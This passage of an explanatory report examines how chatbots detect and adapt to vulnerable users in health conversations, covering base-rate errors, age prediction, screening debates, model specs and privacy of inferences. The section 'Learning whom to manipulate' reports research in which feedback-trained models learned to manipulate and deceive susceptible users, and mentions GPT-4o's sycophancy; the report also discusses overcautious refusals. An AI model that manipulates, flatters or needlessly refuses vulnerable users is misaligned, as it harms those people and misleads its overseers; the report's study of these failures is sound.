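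A short fixed list of facts is therefore unlikely to work for every question. Wu, Sun and colleagues tested all 120 possible sets of three facts for each scenario and concluded that a system should choose case by case which facts to ask for.

Later studies also find that context helps but does not solve the problem. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tested eight models that can interpret images, including GPT-5. Information about the user raised all eight models' scores on every measure of safety, but even the best models rarely got full marks. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) studied assistants that help patients with tasks such as changing a wound dressing. Adding medical and procedural information reduced errors in all seven models but did not eliminate them. Some of the missing facts, such as which packet the patient was holding, would never appear in a user's profile.

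### What happens in real conversations

All these users were invented or taken from online posts. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied real users. The researchers collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 conversations about health. A Gemini model rated ChatGPT's answers on the scale from *Safe for Whom?*, and each conversation received the score of its worst answer. A score of 3 or less counted as high-risk.

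For 5,657 of the conversations, the user had revealed something relevant to their health in an earlier conversation. The researchers collected these facts into a profile and had Gemini use it to rate the answers again. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk were now rated high-risk. The high-risk share rose most for conversations about fitness and lifestyle, by 26 to 30 percentage points in each country. For example, advice to lift heavy weights looks harmless if the rater doesn't know that the user has had surgery.

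Gemini's instructions included the same rule about taking off a point, which is enough to turn a 4 into a high-risk 3 but can't explain the larger changes. Of the 1,757 conversations that had received a perfect 7, 11.4% fell to 3 or below once Gemini saw the profile. No clinician checked these ratings either, and the study did not record whether anyone came to harm.

In the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually already mentioned the ulcer, operation or suicidal thoughts that made the advice dangerous. They report that ChatGPT used such facts to adjust its tone and content but not to add warnings or suggest a doctor. These cases show that having the facts isn't enough, but they don't show how often ChatGPT ignores them, because a conversation in which it used a fact well would probably have been rated safe and would not be among them. Some of the facts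 also came from earlier conversations, which ChatGPT may not have been able to see because it had no memory between conversations in December 2022, when the data begin.

Without profiles, the high-risk share rose steadily in all four countries as models got newer, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. Part of the rise may come from the scoring, because longer conversations have more chances to include a bad answer and newer models may keep people talking longer. The data end in February 2026, before today's leading models were released.

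### Signals of vulnerability

Outside an experiment, a model has to work out who is vulnerable from whatever the user reveals.

| Signal | What it may suggest | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated facts, such as "I take warfarin" | Illness, medicines or age | The fact may be about someone else |
| Wording, such as missing medical terms | Low health literacy | A tired doctor may write the same way |
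| Repeated questions | Health anxiety | A carer or student may also ask repeatedly |
| Distress | A crisis or impaired judgement | People hide distress, or exaggerate it as a joke |
| Stored memory | Long-term illness or an earlier crisis | The information may be out of date |

Facts that users state are the most reliable of these signals, and models respond to them, as they did when users mentioned an eating disorder. But a model can easily attach a fact to the wrong person, for example by giving a mother diabetic diet advice for herself a month after she asked about her son's insulin. Only 46% to 64% of the conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied were about the user's own health, depending on the country. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about a child or other dependent.

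A user's wording is a weak signal of vulnerability. Health literacy only slightly predicts belief in false claims, so even a model that assessed it perfectly would be poor at telling who will believe a wrong answer. The MIRA experiment suggests that models detect when medical terms are missing, but respond by leaving out useful information. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) also reports that medical models become less accurate when patients describe an illness in their own words.

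The evidence on repeated questions comes mainly from search logs, which don't show how people feel. A chatbot has more information, since someone who asks for the fifth time whether a flutter in the chest is dangerous may also say that they can't sleep. Repetition is therefore more useful as a reason to ask how someone is feeling than as proof that they are anxious.

Mpathic's tests showed that a model's ability to recognise distress depends a lot on how openly the user expresses it. People in the most danger may have the strongest reasons to hide it. For instance, someone who wants to keep starving themselves can ask for a low-calorie meal plan without saying why.

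Stored memory can supply facts that a user doesn't think to repeat, but in the four-country study, almost two-thirds of health conversations had no earlier conversation that revealed anything relevant. Memory can also make a model less careful. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless details about users led models to treat harmful requests as innocent.

Some systems combine these signals. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes one that builds a profile of the user from the chat history and gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100. Depending on the score, it allows a normal answer, adds safeguards, offers an alternative or refuses. Any such system needs a cut-off, which will misclassify some people.

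### When most of the people flagged are not vulnerable

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 100 of them are vulnerable. A detector has 80% sensitivity, so it flags 80% of the vulnerable users, and 90% specificity, so it leaves 90% of the others unflagged.

| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

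Only 80 of the 170 people flagged, or 47%, are vulnerable. The detector wrongly flags a small share of the other users, but there are nine times as many of them as vulnerable users. It also misses 20 vulnerable people, who would get no extra protection.

Reducing false alarms would make the flags more accurate than catching more vulnerable people would. If sensitivity rose to 100%, the detector would flag 190 people and be right about only 53% of them. If specificity rose to 98% instead, it would flag 98 people and be right about 82% of them, but it would still miss 20 vulnerable people.

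Rarer kinds of vulnerability are much harder to detect. In the Claude study, about one conversation in 300 involved severe vulnerability. At that rate, the same detector would flag eight of the ten severe cases in 3,000 conversations and wrongly flag 299 others. If it checked ten conversations from each user and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 65% of ordinary users at least once.

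How much these errors matter depends on what the chatbot does next. Asking a wrongly flagged user about their medicines takes a few seconds of their time, while refusing to answer could deprive them of useful advice.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI already tries to recognise one vulnerable group of ChatGPT users, people under 18. It announced the rollout of age prediction on 20 January 2026 (Android Authority, *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction*, 2026). In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a more restricted version for every user under 18 it can detect (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

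OpenAI's age prediction system considers the general topics a person discusses, when and how they use ChatGPT, and how old the account is, according to the help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* (current in late November 2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* adds the user's stated age to the list. The prediction can overrule the date of birth a user gave at sign-up, and it can change over time. Users whom the system places in the teen version see less content that promotes unhealthy dieting, extreme beauty standards or body shaming, among other restrictions.

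OpenAI says the prediction is "not perfect", and the help page gives no error rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults got stuck in the teen version. If the system were as accurate as the imaginary detector and one account in ten belonged to a teenager, more than half of the accounts it flagged as teenagers' would belong to adults.

An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that it receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and that Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI stops predicting a person's age once they have verified it. Some accounts can't appeal, but a fault in the mobile apps shows some of their users the option anyway. Some adults refuse to send a selfie, and one told OpenAI's critics online that they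 would rather cancel their subscription.

Complaints will mostly come from adults wrongly placed in the teen version, because a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has little reason to report the error. Age is also easier to check than most kinds of vulnerability, because a passport can prove it, while no document can show that someone is not lonely, frightened or inclined to believe a chatbot.

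A chatbot that knows a user's age may still miss other dangers. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about media and technology. Testers used accounts linked to a parent, with one posing as a 13-year-old. Even after an hour of conversation about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder, ChatGPT did not alert the parent. The missing alerts don't show whether ChatGPT failed to recognise the danger or recognised it and did not send a warning.

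### Do models ask for what they need to know?

A model can ask about a user's circumstances instead of guessing whether they are vulnerable, but often it doesn't. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) gives the example of a patient who asks what to take for a headache without mentioning their medical history or medicines. Leading models often don't detect what is missing, and give a general answer or a list of options with caveats. The model that answered the inheritance question did invite the user to describe their debts and savings, but only after giving its advice.

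Researchers are trying to change this. The headache study proposes using a map of medical knowledge to find the plausible answers to a question, then asking only for facts that would help choose between them. *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning* (2025) trains models to look for details missing from a user's question, such as past illnesses, allergies and test results.

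Wu, Sun and colleagues built a system called RAISE, which works with existing models and needs no retraining. It works in two stages:

1. Before anyone uses the system, it searches for the most useful order in which to ask for facts about sample users, and stores the results.
2. When a new question arrives, it finds the stored order for a similar question and asks for one fact at a time. After each reply, it decides whether it knows enough to answer safely.

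The models' average safety score on PENGUIN was 2.86 out of 5 without RAISE. Delaying the answer until the system had enough information raised the score to 3.56, and choosing the questions well raised it to 3.77. With an average of 2.7 questions, RAISE achieved about 80% of the improvement from giving the models all ten facts. More than three-quarters of RAISE's gain came from delaying the answer, so even a model that is not very good at choosing questions might benefit from asking some.

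Real people may be less patient with RAISE's questions than the users in a benchmark. If one in ten gave up at each question, about a quarter would leave before getting an answer. Some of them might then ask a chatbot that answers immediately.

Asking questions also reveals some kinds of vulnerability better than others. A person on blood thinners who asks about a sore knee will probably name the drug if the model asks about medicines. Someone with undiagnosed kidney disease won't know to mention it, and a teenager who wants to hide an eating disorder can deny it.

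## Should models answer vulnerable users differently?

Adaptation means changing an answer based on known or inferred information about the user's vulnerability. It can be as mild as choosing shorter words or as drastic as refusing to answer, so an argument for one kind of adaptation may not support another.

### Six ways to adapt

Suppose someone asks whether to take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and earlier messages suggest that they are elderly and take a blood thinner.

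| Adaptation | What the model might do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler wording | Write "bleeding in the stomach" instead of "gastrointestinal haemorrhage" | A detail the user needs disappears with the jargon |
| Added warning | Warn against combining ibuprofen with blood thinners | Users who see many warnings stop reading them |
| Clarifying question | Ask which other medicines the user takes | The user gives up, or doesn't know |
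| Referral | Suggest asking a pharmacist | The user has nobody to ask or can't pay |
| Withheld content | Leave out the dose | The user guesses the dose |
| Refusal | Decline to discuss painkillers | The user asks a worse source |

When done well, the first four leave the user with at least as much useful information as before. Withholding and refusing leave the user with less, so a model needs much better evidence of vulnerability to justify them. Adapting does more good than harm on average when pb is greater than (1 − p)c, where p is the chance that the user is vulnerable, b is the benefit of adapting to a vulnerable user, and c is the harm of adapting to anyone else.

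The imaginary detector in the previous section correctly flagged 80 vulnerable people and wrongly flagged 90 others. Adapting answers for everyone it flagged would be worthwhile if the benefit to each vulnerable person were more than about 1.1 times the harm to each person wrongly flagged. For severe crises, where it flagged eight people correctly and 299 wrongly, the benefit would need to be more than about 37 times the harm. Asking the user a quick question about medicines could easily meet both conditions, but refusing to answer might meet neither.

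ChatGPT already refers some users to other sources of help. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update meant to help the model recognise distress and guide people towards support. OpenAI made the update with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, and reports that it cut replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. This figure covers only the model's replies, so it doesn't show how many people sought or got help. OpenAI has also added local helplines to ChatGPT. Suggesting a free helpline is more useful than suggesting an appointment to someone who can't afford a doctor.

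### Equal answers, unequal harm

One argument for adapting answers to the user is that the same words can help one person and injure another, as the ratings in *Safe for Whom?* suggest. Generic advice tends to suit healthy adults, so giving everyone the same answer also favours some users over others. A pharmacist who sold ibuprofen to a customer they knew was taking warfarin could not defend the sale by saying that every customer gets the same service.

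This argument is strong when the user has stated the relevant fact. If someone has told a chatbot about a stomach ulcer, ignoring the ulcer doesn't make the answer fairer. The argument is weaker when the model is guessing from the user's wording. The experiments with invented biographies and with plainer questions suggest that models already respond to such clues, often by giving worse answers.

Supporters of adaptation can fairly reply that these models' failures are no reason to avoid adapting answers well. But the models gave those users less without being told to, so a developer that encourages adaptation has to check how its model adapts. Mistakes in personalised answers may also do more damage, since people in the British trial followed GPT-4o's advice more often when it had information about them.

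### Medicine's argument about screening

Doctors in the United States have had a similar debate about health literacy. Some wanted clinics to screen patients for low health literacy so staff could give extra help to those who needed it. Others thought clinics should communicate clearly with everyone instead. Hadden and Kripalani (2019), in *Health Literacy 2.0*, describe both approaches and argue for combining them.

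Paasche-Orlow and Wolf argued in 2008 that clinics should not screen patients for literacy, at least for the time being. They accepted that short tests might identify patients with limited literacy, but nobody had shown that a screening programme made such patients better off. Screening could also make patients feel ashamed and alienate them from their doctors. *Risks associated with low functional health literacy in an Australian population* gives the general principle behind this argument, that screening without an effective treatment to follow it offers patients nothing and may hurt them.

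A randomised trial by Seligman and colleagues supports their view. The researchers screened diabetic patients at a public hospital and told some of the doctors which of their patients had limited health literacy. The trial covered 63 doctors and 182 such patients. The doctors who were told were more likely to use recommended ways of communicating, but their patients ended up no more confident about managing their diabetes. Only 81% of these doctors were satisfied with the visits, compared with 93% of the others. Identifying the patients who needed help did little good because the doctors had no training or support in providing it.

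Quick screening questions also miss many people. *The Single Item Literacy Screener* (Morris, MacLean and colleagues, 2006) tested one question on 999 adults with diabetes. The question identified 54% of those with limited reading ability and wrongly flagged 17% of the rest.

The argument about shame has not held up as well. Hadden and Kripalani report that 90% of patients think it useful for doctors and nurses to know about such difficulties. They say the studies that found embarrassment gave patients something like a school test, and that patients don't object to respectful questions about how well they cope with medical forms. Two American health systems had asked more than 615,000 patients such questions, usually in under a minute each. This is good evidence that patients don't hate being screened, but it doesn't show that screening helps them.

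### Universal precautions

The alternative is health literacy universal precautions, in which clinics assume that any patient may have trouble understanding. The name comes from infection control, where staff handle all blood as if it were infectious. American researchers turned the approach into a toolkit in 2010. The toolkit covers clearer speech, writing and signs, as well as help with managing medicines. It also promotes "teach-back", in which patients explain in their own words what they are going to do, so that staff can correct misunderstandings.

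This protects people whom screening would miss, including good readers who have just received frightening news, and it requires no guess about who is vulnerable. *How the stigma of low literacy can impair patient-professional spoken interactions*, a study based on patients' own accounts, supports adapting health services and their information for people with low literacy. But it adds that more information will not make patients partners in their care if they and staff still communicate badly.

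Clinics have struggled to follow the toolkit. Hadden and Kripalani cite an analysis by Liang and Brach in which 70% of patients said they always received easy-to-understand instructions, but only 29% reported teach-back. These figures measure how often staff used the methods, not whether patients became healthier. The toolkit also combines so many changes that it would be hard to measure the effect of any one.

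There is better evidence for individual programmes. In one run by the University of North Carolina, a pharmacist-led team worked with 217 patients with poorly controlled diabetes. The team used pictures and focused on the most important things patients had to do. The programme worked best for patients with low literacy, so clear teaching can narrow the gap between patients without singling anyone out. But patients also got a year of close attention, which may have mattered more than the teaching style. A later diabetes programme built around literacy and numeracy had a modest effect on blood sugar, and much of that effect faded after the programme ended.

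### What changes when the adviser is a chatbot

Hadden and Kripalani want clinics to communicate clearly with every patient and also screen patients, because staff time is limited. A clinic that can't offer every patient a long session with a pharmacist has to choose who gets one. A chatbot could write clearly for every user, offer to explain again and use teach-back at any hour, all at almost no extra cost, so there is much less reason to choose who gets help.

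The case against tailoring is also weaker for chatbots. The doctors in Seligman's trial learned about a problem they were not equipped to deal with, while a chatbot can easily change its next sentence. But the change still has to work. A model that detects low health literacy and responds by leaving out useful content repeats the mistake Paasche-Orlow and Wolf warned about, which is screening people without having anything better to offer them.

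A chatbot can assess a user without asking any questions, which avoids embarrassment. But unlike a patient who fills in a clinic's reading questionnaire, the user may not know they are being assessed, so they can't correct a wrong guess.

Users can take in only so many warnings. An answer about potassium salt could warn people with kidney disease, people with heart failure and people on several blood pressure drugs. If a safe answer needed ten warnings and the average reader took in four, someone with one relevant condition would have about a 40% chance of noticing the right one. A model that first asked about illnesses and medicines could show that reader only the warning that applied.

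Sometimes no single answer is safest for everyone. Counting carbohydrates can protect someone who injects insulin but trigger a relapse in someone who has recovered from anorexia. Universal precautions therefore work well for preventing unclear wording and for sharing information that everyone needs, such as the signs of an emergency, but less well for advice that is unsafe only for certain people.

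Teach-back also cannot catch wrong advice, because it checks only whether the user understood the answer. If a chatbot has recommended ibuprofen to someone on blood thinners, that person could explain the advice perfectly in their own words and still be harmed by following it.

### How much does plain wording leave out?

Clearer wording for everyone seems the least controversial proposal, but models sometimes lose information when they simplify. *REPQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss with 533 health questions that ordinary people ask, each with an expert-reviewed answer. It tested 25 models, all now old, and asked them to write at about a fifth-grade reading level without medical jargon.

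The researchers measured reading difficulty partly with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Text with ten words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word scores about 4.8. The formula measures only length, so false text can score as well as true text.

To measure accuracy, another model used each answer to try to pick the correct option in a multiple-choice question based on the experts' answer. A low score can therefore mean that the answer was true but incomplete.

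The researchers also trained three small models to write more simply. Each model wrote several answers to the same question and learned to favour the ones that scored best. The score rewarded a reading level near grade 6 and few medical terms. Apart from a penalty for trivial answers, it didn't depend on what the answers said. One version of the training put extra weight on avoiding medical terms. The table shows how that version affected the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three models.

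| Type of question | Ordinary answer | Asked to write simply | Trained to write simply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 85.5% | 69.8% | 75.5% |
| Facts | 79.3% | 69.2% | 76.3% |
| Definitions | 92.5% | 85.1% | 91.0% |
| Reasons | 86.2% | 79.7% | 82.6% |

Simplifying reduced accuracy for every type of question, and most of all for advice, where a missing detail is most likely to affect what someone does. Training Qwen to write simply reduced accuracy less than asking it to, perhaps because it oversimplified when asked, writing its advice at a grade level of 3.6. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 73.0% on advice questions when asked to write simply and 64.8% after training. In one simplified answer about cholesterol drugs, a trained model named statins but covered the other types in one vague sentence. A patient who can't tolerate statins would need to know about the others.

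A good enough model can apparently write simply and still include nearly everything. When asked to write simply, OpenAI's o4-mini answered advice questions at a grade level of 3.1 and scored 80.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 81.3%, writing at almost a ninth-grade level. Developers could also reward both completeness and readability in training, which Qiu and colleagues did not do.

Lower accuracy in this test doesn't necessarily mean that people learn less from simple answers, because the reader was a language model, which can process long words easily. Based on Qwen's figures for advice, a person would learn as much from the simple answer as from the ordinary one if they absorbed a share about 23% larger. Someone who absorbs 60% of an ordinary answer would have to absorb about 74% of the simple one. That seems plausible for a poor reader but unlikely for a good one, who already understands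 most of the ordinary answer. The best solution may be a short, plain answer with the details underneath.

Few studies test what people understand. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites information about diabetes and retries if the text is too hard. The system lowered the average reading level for 30 questions from grade 7.1 to 4.3. Ten people then rated its answers, and in 45 of 49 responses they said they would use it again. But their ratings wouldn't reflect omissions they didn't know about.

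The system also replaces "glycated haemoglobin" with "blood sugar test". Glycated haemoglobin reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months, while a finger-prick test gives the level at that moment. A patient who confuses them might think one good morning reading means their diabetes is under control.

### Asking instead of guessing

Users can often supply facts that a model would otherwise have to guess from stereotypes. A question such as "Do you take any other medicines?" also lets them decide what to reveal. In the RAISE experiments, asking fewer than three questions on average achieved most of the safety gain of a full profile. A chatbot could also let users choose how it answers, for example by offering short and detailed versions or a setting that leaves out calorie counts.

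Letting users choose their own settings works less well for people who don't know they need protection or don't want it. People who read poorly but think they read well might see no reason to pick a simpler or more cautious setting. Someone who wants to keep starving themselves may turn off a setting that hides calories. Many people will never open the settings menu, so they will get whatever the developer chose as the default.

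Asking users about their risks seems less insulting when everyone with the same problem gets the same question. For example, a chatbot could ask everybody with a sore knee whether they take blood thinners. Asking only people who write badly how well they read means judging them by their writing.

Every answer should include the information that everyone needs, in words that most people understand. When advice is unsafe only for some people, the model should ask every user the relevant question and adapt to the reply. Neither approach does much about claims that are false for everyone. Those require more accurate answers, and when a model can detect that an answer is unreliable, it should tell every user.

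### Paternalism and stereotypes

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. A warning is barely paternalistic, since the user can ignore it, and a question is hardly more so. Refusing to give a dose or discuss a diet is much more clearly paternalistic. Such a refusal is especially hard to justify when the user's vulnerability is only a guess, because a wrong guess denies a competent adult information on the basis of statistics about other people.

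The objection is weaker when the vulnerability affects the choice itself. A person in a manic episode who asks for help spending their savings may soon wish that someone had slowed them down. Even then, the model can first point out what the money was for, suggest waiting a week, or ask whether a friend knows about the plan. Refusing immediately ends a conversation in which the model might have persuaded the person to reconsider.

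Stereotyping is a different problem, because a model can stereotype someone while giving them exactly what they asked for. For example, it puts a larger person with an eating disorder in danger if it treats them as an ordinary dieter and gives them the advice they requested. Accurate group averages don't solve this, because individuals differ from the average. In the earlier example, half the members of the higher-risk group were at lower risk than user A, but they would still get the treatment designed for the others.

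How unfair it is to treat a user according to a group average depends on how the model uses that average. If older people are more likely to take blood thinners, a model might reasonably be quicker to ask a 75-year-old about them. A healthy 75-year-old can answer in a few seconds, and the model can then rely on the answer instead of the average. But if the model gave older people shorter explanations because their health literacy is lower on average, it would harm many good readers without their knowing it. A model can reduce this risk by using weak clues such as age only to add questions or information, and by leaving information out only when it has clear evidence for doing so.

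### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI tries to combine care with respect for users' choices in its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. That version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

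Two of the five core values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec bear directly on vulnerable users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection of the spec explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what a person wants.

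The Spec also warns against taking this too far. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants risks paternalism. Instead, the model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked and help them reflect. The Spec's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can mention the possible regret, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

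Older commitments also limit adaptation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in products such as ChatGPT, and says that personalisation should never override any but the Spec's weakest rules. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left the section containing both promises unchanged. Dropping an emergency warning because the user seemed to read poorly would break the promise of access to safety information. The Spec also allows OpenAI to vary some rules with a user's age.

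Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach. It tells Claude to treat users by default as adults it can trust, though not unconditionally. Claude should adjust its behaviour if there are signs that a user is a minor, but should not assume this on weak evidence. If a legal activity is dangerous only to the person asking, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's document emphasises character, while OpenAI's relies more on principles and rules of action.

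Both companies thus prefer warning and discussion to overruling the user, which suits the risks of the six kinds of adaptation. Some cases are still hard, such as when someone who once mentioned anorexia asks for a 1,200-calorie meal plan, and following their intent conflicts with caring for their circumstances. The angry email is much easier, because most people would be glad of the reminder. Mowshowitz argues that many of the Spec's new examples are similarly easy, with answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

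### Learning whom to manipulate

A model that can recognise vulnerable people can also exploit them, even if nobody intends it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users and much older models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Models trained to earn positive feedback from these users reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them to get it. In one exchange, a model told a recovering addict that he needed a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the week.

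When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Training can lead to this because it rewards a model for telling the two groups apart. Suppose manipulating a susceptible user raises approval by one point and manipulating anyone else lowers it by one. Manipulating everyone would change the average score by −0.96, while manipulating only the susceptible 2% would raise it by 0.02.

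Adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad examples helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

Real users may not reward manipulation as consistently as simulated ones, but similar pressures exist in real use. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's rules already discouraged this, and the company linked the problem to changes meant to make better use of user feedback. In the study of real Claude conversations, users also gave more positive ratings than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or values. A developer that trained on such ratings without correcting for this would reward responses that carry that risk.

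OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising for users' benefit instead of revenue or time spent on its site. That rules out deliberate exploitation, but the models in the 2024 experiment learned to target people without being instructed to.

Ordinary testing could easily miss a model that becomes more flattering or less truthful with susceptible users. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none. Testers would do better to write pairs of conversations that differ only in signs of susceptibility and compare the model's answers. Developers could also judge answers to vulnerable people by their accuracy and later effects instead of by how much those people liked them.

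## What does adapting to vulnerability cost in privacy?

A chatbot that adapts to vulnerable users needs information about them, and that information can hurt them even if it makes every answer safer. Someone asking about a sore knee may be glad that the chatbot takes their blood thinner into account, but not that the company has a record that they seem confused. The loss of privacy depends partly on what the system infers, but more on what happens to that inference afterwards.

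### Why a guess can be sensitive

An inferred attribute is something a system guesses about a person from other data. Suppose a chatbot adds "possible eating disorder" to a young woman's account because she keeps asking about the calories in soup. If the guess is right, the company knows something she may not have told her doctor or her mother. She didn't choose to reveal it, and she can't object to a note she doesn't know about. An advertiser who obtained the note could use it to sell her diet pills.

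The guess can do similar damage if it is wrong. She might be training as a caterer, but an employer or insurer who saw the note couldn't tell that it was false. A wrong guess of "low literacy" could also harm her. In the MIRA experiment, models left more out of their answers when a question's wording suggested low health literacy, and a stored label might have the same effect on every later answer, however well she wrote.

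A chatbot that stored the flags from the hypothetical detector described earlier would hold sensitive information about 80 people and false records about another 90.

### Guessing from ordinary text

Language models can guess a lot about a writer from text that seems to reveal little. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models that are now several generations old. In one example, a commuter complains about getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 worked out that the writer lived in Melbourne, where this unusual manoeuvre is common.

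The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and had nine models guess attributes such as age, sex, location and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on education (67.8%) and income (62.5%), which are more closely related to vulnerability.

The researchers chose forums where people often reveal personal details, and they counted only attributes that human readers had been fairly sure about, which came to about two per user. These figures therefore don't mean that GPT-4 could discover most facts about any Reddit user. Removing obvious clues gave only partial protection. After a commercial tool deleted places, dates, ages and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%.

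Newer models can infer a lot about a person from a single conversation about mental health. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play 240 people with profiles drawn from an American health survey, and told it to write briefly and treat personal facts as private. A separate model still recovered 33% to 41% of each profile, or roughly seven to nine of 21 attributes. When it inferred an attribute, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time.

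All but one of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. This is not very surprising, because every conversation was about a difficult period in the person's life. A model playing a patient may also give more hints than a real patient would, although the amount of disclosure was similar to that in real counselling transcripts.

### From one answer to an advertisement

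Suppose a chatbot guesses that someone asking about ibuprofen is elderly. It can use the guess to ask about other medicines, then discard it when the conversation ends. If it stores the guess, a mistaken one can affect answers for years, and anyone who borrows the phone may find it. Linking the guess to an account connects it to a name, a payment card and perhaps medical records, so a data breach would reveal whom it describes. Companies that use the guess for advertising can profit from the person's weakness.

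Most of the safety benefit may come from using personal details within the conversation, which is also the least intrusive use. In the RAISE experiments, asking a few questions achieved most of the gain from having a full profile. Using those details for advertising does not make the answer safer.

Users seem to make similar distinctions. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences a model had drawn from their conversations. The participants were more often curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some inferences were wrong, and others were right but the person didn't want the system to have or use them. Participants were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps doing so.

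People who let researchers analyse their ChatGPT histories probably worry less about privacy than most. The concern about advertisers is practical, because Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has already introduced advertisements based on the context of conversations.

### What ChatGPT remembers

Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, not just facts the user has asked it to keep, according to the help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may be incomplete. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but doesn't delete the source. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

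Users who want more privacy can start a temporary chat, which creates no memories, and stop it from using existing ones. But neither this nor turning memory off prevents every use of earlier conversations. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs that a user may harm themselves or someone else. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. It may use such information even in a temporary chat, according to OpenAI's help page.

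Storing signs of vulnerability is easiest to justify for suicidal crises, because someone in crisis may not repeat what they said last week, and a mistake could be fatal. OpenAI reports that the update improved safe responses about suicide and self-harm by 39% in its own difficult multi-conversation tests. However, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, and the announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct them. Storing a guess that someone reads poorly is much harder to justify, because a chatbot can write clearly for everyone.

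### Medical records in ChatGPT

OpenAI loosened its rules for connected medical records during 2026. The table compares the rules in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), which announced a small early release, and *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced the wider American release, with the rules in November.

| | January | July | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use the records | In a separate health space | In any chat | In any chat |
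| Default permission | Automatic within the health space | Asks first | Allows "low-risk actions" for new connections |
| Memories from health chats | Stay in the health space | Can affect other chats | Can affect other chats |
| Training models on chats that use the records | No | No | Possible, depending on the user's settings |

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for ending the separation. Among people with early access, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the health space. If a chatbot can access information about a user's nut allergy only in that space, it can't use it when the user asks for recipes elsewhere. But sharing health information across chats makes it more likely to appear where the user doesn't expect it.

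The change to OpenAI's training policy is harder to explain as a safety measure for the individual user. In early November, OpenAI promised on its help page *Health in ChatGPT* that it would not train its main models on conversations using connected records, whatever the user's settings. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, allows such training if the user's settings permit it. OpenAI says the training will help make ChatGPT a better health assistant.

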